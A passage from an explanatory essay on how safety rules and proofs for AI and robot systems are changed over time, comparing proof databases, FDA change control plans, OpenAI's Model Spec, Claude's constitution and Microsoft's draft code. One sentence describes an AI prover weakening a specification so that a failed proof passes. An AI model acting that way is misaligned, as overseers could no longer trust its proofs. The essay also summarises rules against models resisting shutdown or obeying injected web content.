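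Engineers record which assumptions, definitions and earlier results each proof uses. When one of these changes, software can recheck only the proofs that depend on it. Ammann wants to build this into the database that stores models, specifications and proofs. The database would accept a change only if the necessary proofs still hold, and it would keep a history of who tried what, including failed attempts.

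Such a database could also catch changes that are safe separately but unsafe together. Suppose the backup takes over at 1.5 metres. One engineer raises the top speed from 1.5 to 1.6 metres per second, which requires a takeover distance of at least 1.44 metres. Another, still assuming the old speed, shortens the takeover distance to 1.3 metres, which would be safe at that speed because only 1.275 metres is needed. Ordinary version-control software would combine the two edits without warning if they are on different lines, and the robot could then run into the road. In Ammann's design, the software would reject the combination and report which constraint it violates.

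A new limit should apply only to trips that start after the change, unless the danger is serious enough to justify stopping every robot where it is. If the trip limit falls from 0.003 to 0.002 just after a robot has made a fast crossing, the robot has already used up the whole new allowance. The shield would then block even a slow crossing and leave the robot stranded between two roads.

### What AI changes about the cost

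Proofs about changing software used to take a lot of work to maintain. A person repairing a proof usually tries to save as much of it as possible, while an AI prover can discard the broken part and search for a new one. Claude's proofs about open-source libraries are so long that hardly anyone would want to repair one by hand. But the published results for those libraries and for Signal concern first proofs, and it is less clear how much work it takes to keep such proofs up to date through years of changes. Ammann lists maintenance of the programme's own tools after the programme ends in 2027 as an open question.

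Faster proof repair could encourage engineers to set stricter criteria. Tightening a limit often requires a new proof that the system meets it, but loosening one never does. When proofs take months, engineers facing a deadline have a reason to prefer the looser limit. That reason mostly disappears if an AI prover can check the stricter limit overnight.

The prover must not be able to edit the specification, or it could make a failed proof succeed by weakening the requirement. People also have to review each change to the specification, including its effect on every rule that uses a changed definition. Up-to-date proofs don't show that the specification still serves its purpose, as Fedorin notes in *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language* (2026).

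### Changes approved in advance

American medical regulators have a procedure for AI systems that change after they go on sale. Under a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer can make certain changes to a device without applying for permission each time. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe:

- the changes the manufacturer intends to make,
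- how it will develop, test and introduce them, and
- how they will affect the device.

The FDA, which regulates medicines and medical devices in the United States, reviews the plan as part of the application to sell the device.

For example, a company might sell software that looks for signs of a stroke on brain scans. The company's plan could allow it to retrain the software every three months, as long as each new version finds at least 95% of the strokes in a fixed set of scans. The company could then release a version that finds 96%. It couldn't use the plan to lower the standard to 90%, or to start selling the software for a disease the plan doesn't cover.

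The plan therefore lets the system change while the criteria stay the same, and the company's wording of those criteria matters a great deal. Suppose the plan required only that the share of strokes each version finds be at most one percentage point lower than the previous version's. Ten updates could all pass and still reduce that share from 95% to 85%.

Outsiders have a say mostly in the general rules. Anyone can send the FDA comments on its guidance at any time, but this doesn't give patients a vote on a particular company's plan. The guidance changes slowly. The FDA published a draft in April 2023 and the final version 20 months later, with few major differences, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* (2024).

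### How developers revise their own rules

AI companies don't have to ask a regulator before rewriting the documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI has published the most about how it does this. Anyone at the company can propose a change to its Model Spec, and a group from several departments approves the final text. Changes usually come from public feedback, problems found inside the company, new safety policies, or new products and capabilities.

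| Date | Main changes to the Model Spec |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | More freedom to discuss and debate ideas, and to customise models |
| September 2025 | Rules for agents that act in the world; a new top level of rules that no conversation can override |
| October 2025 | Guidance on delusions, mania and emotional reliance on a chatbot |
| December 2025 | Principles for users aged 13 to 17 |
| August 2026 | Clearer rules on relationships with teenagers; outdated guidance for older models removed |
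| October 2026 | Clearer guidance on core values, human intent, oversight and memory |

(The last entry comes from Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which tracks software releases.)

The rules and the models don't always change together. OpenAI tries to keep the Spec up to three months ahead of its current models, but in October 2025 the model seems to have changed first. On 3 October OpenAI released a model trained to recognise signs of distress, and on 27 October it extended the Spec's guidance on mental health.

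When training produces behaviour that conflicts with the Spec, OpenAI treats the conflict as a serious bug, but may resolve it by changing either the behaviour or the Spec. Changing the Spec is reasonable if the rule was a mistake. But if the behaviour was merely hard to train away, changing the Spec would lower the standard to whatever the model already does. Outsiders can tell which reason applied only if OpenAI explains the change.

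Anthropic's procedure is less visible. It published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. *Claude’s Constitution* describes itself as the final authority on the company's vision for Claude and says that all other guidance and training should be consistent with it. It replaced earlier versions that listed separate principles, because Anthropic had come to believe that models need to understand the reasons for a rule to judge new situations well. Anthropic still kept firm prohibitions for the highest stakes (TechInformed's *Anthropic unveils new constitution to guide Claude’s behaviour*).

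This may well produce better behaviour, but it makes revisions harder to assess. Anyone can see what has gone when a company deletes a rule from a list, but when it rewrites a paragraph of explanation, even the company may struggle to predict the effect on a model's behaviour. A prover isn't much help either, because such a paragraph doesn't define a set of acceptable behaviours.

On 14 September 2026, Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct for the models it develops itself (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Gibson (2026, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*) reports that the public had six weeks to comment, after which Microsoft would revise the code and use it to guide model development from 2027. Customers and users can't override the code's "red lines", which include bans on helping with cyberattacks and weapons of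 mass destruction.

Two of the draft's rules affect how people can change a model later. Models must not resist correction, modification or shutdown by authorised people, and they must not let web pages or other outside content alter their core rules. Without these rules, a model could reject a new limit or let a website replace an existing one. The draft also requires a model that delegates work to other AI agents to hold them to rules at least as strict as its own, so if Microsoft tightened a rule for the main model, those agents would have to meet the tighter rule too.

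| Rules | Who may propose a change | Who decides | What is published | What outsiders can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA change control plans | The manufacturer | The FDA | The guidance on plans | Comment on the guidance at any time |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Any employee; the public can send feedback | A group of OpenAI staff | Current text, release notes and past versions | Criticise it |
| Claude's constitution | Anthropic; the public contributed to an experimental version in 2023 | Anthropic | The text, which anyone may copy | Criticise it |
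| Microsoft's draft code | Microsoft; the public during the consultation | Microsoft | The draft | Comment for six weeks |

Only the FDA's procedure requires approval from someone outside the company. Public criticism can still be useful. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, for instance, reviews the February 2025 revision in detail. But OpenAI doesn't have to answer such criticism, and readers who disagree with its decisions cannot appeal.

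### Too easy to loosen, or too hard to correct

A company that can change its rules alone may loosen them when they become expensive to follow. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic dropped its commitment to keep the risk from its own models acceptable regardless of what other companies did.

Anthropic argued that the world might end up less safe if only careful developers paused. This differs from the four causes described above, since the company didn't claim that its models had turned out to be safer than it thought, or that people had become willing to accept more risk. The argument could be true, but outsiders can hardly test it. It also sets no limit on how far commitments can be weakened, because if a competitor's carelessness justifies one weaker commitment, more carelessness could justify another. The company gains commercially from the conclusion, so it shouldn't be the only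 judge of the argument.

Developers may loosen rules for reasons other than commercial pressure. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* presents the February 2025 revision as a way to remove arbitrary restrictions on debate while keeping protections against real harm. Rules that are too strict also cause problems, and a procedure that allowed only tightening would make those problems permanent.

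Rules that are hard to change can preserve early mistakes. Aviation has kept its one-in-a-billion limit for decades, although the limit rests partly on a rough guess about the number of possible failures. That guess seems to have done little harm, but AI developers may be less lucky because they are writing rules for systems that nobody has used for long. Microsoft's draft, for example, forbids its models to write exploit code, which attackers use to break into computers. Security teams also write it to prove that a flaw in their own system is real. If the ban became very hard to amend, it could keep defenders from using a tool that attackers obtain elsewhere.

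Requiring everyone's consent to a change doesn't solve this, because it favours whatever rule came first. If the robot's limit started at 0.005, customers could block a reduction to 0.003, and if it started at 0.001, older residents could block an increase to 0.003. The town would keep whichever limit it started with, even with the same people and robots.

For rules that a developer controls alone, careless loosening seems the greater danger at present. A sensible compromise is to let anyone responsible for safety tighten a limit immediately, but to require notice and outside approval before loosening it. This works well when a stricter rule only adds delay or expense. But delay can be dangerous, as it is for a robot carrying a defibrillator, so the rules also need an emergency exception with somebody clearly in charge of it.

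### Safeguards against bad changes

Public version histories are the easiest protection to provide. OpenAI keeps an archive of every version of the Model Spec since its second release in February 2025, so outsiders can see what changed and judge each model by the rules in force at the time. In OpenAI's own tests, newer models follow the Spec better than older ones, but the company acknowledges that a small part of the improvement comes from measuring old models against newer rules.

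Outsiders can keep their own histories, which helps if a company changes a page without announcing it. ConductAtlas (2026), an automated tracker, recorded that OpenAI's page on safety standards changed on 5 September 2026, losing links to several technical reports and gaining a "Load more" button. The tracker rated the change as low severity, and the links may just have moved behind the button. But an important change can also be a small edit, such as replacing 0.003 with 0.03 in one sentence, so someone who understands the rules has to read the differences.

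A notice period gives people time to object to a change and gives customers time to recheck any proofs that depend on the old rules. A version history doesn't, because it shows a change only after it has happened. But notice periods slow changes down. Six weeks' notice for each of the five versions of Anthropic's scaling policy, one after another, would have taken 30 weeks, longer than the company took to issue them all. Requiring notice only for changes that loosen a rule would avoid most of the delay, though companies and critics will sometimes disagree about which changes those are.

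Independent reviewers can settle such disagreements if they see the evidence and have the power to refuse. When METR reviewed Anthropic, it had neither in full, because Anthropic could redact its reports and didn't need METR's consent. The FDA can refuse a change plan, so manufacturers have a strong reason to answer its questions.

An expiry date stops a rule from staying in force just because nobody has reviewed it. The town could set the robot's limit for two years, after which it lapses unless the town renews it. If the robots may not operate once the limit has lapsed, the company will make sure the review takes place, but if they may then operate without a limit, the company does best by delaying the review.

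Guarantees can have expiry dates for the same reason. The proof that three slow crossings carry a risk of 0.0015 will still be valid in ten years, but it relies on a figure of 0.0005 per crossing that came from particular roads, drivers and weather. The makers could set an expiry date for that figure and withdraw the guarantee if they haven't collected new data by then. They should also record which version of the robot's software the proof covers, because after a year of updates it may no longer apply. Ammann notes that people who rely on somebody else's proof need good reason to believe that it concerns the system in front of them.
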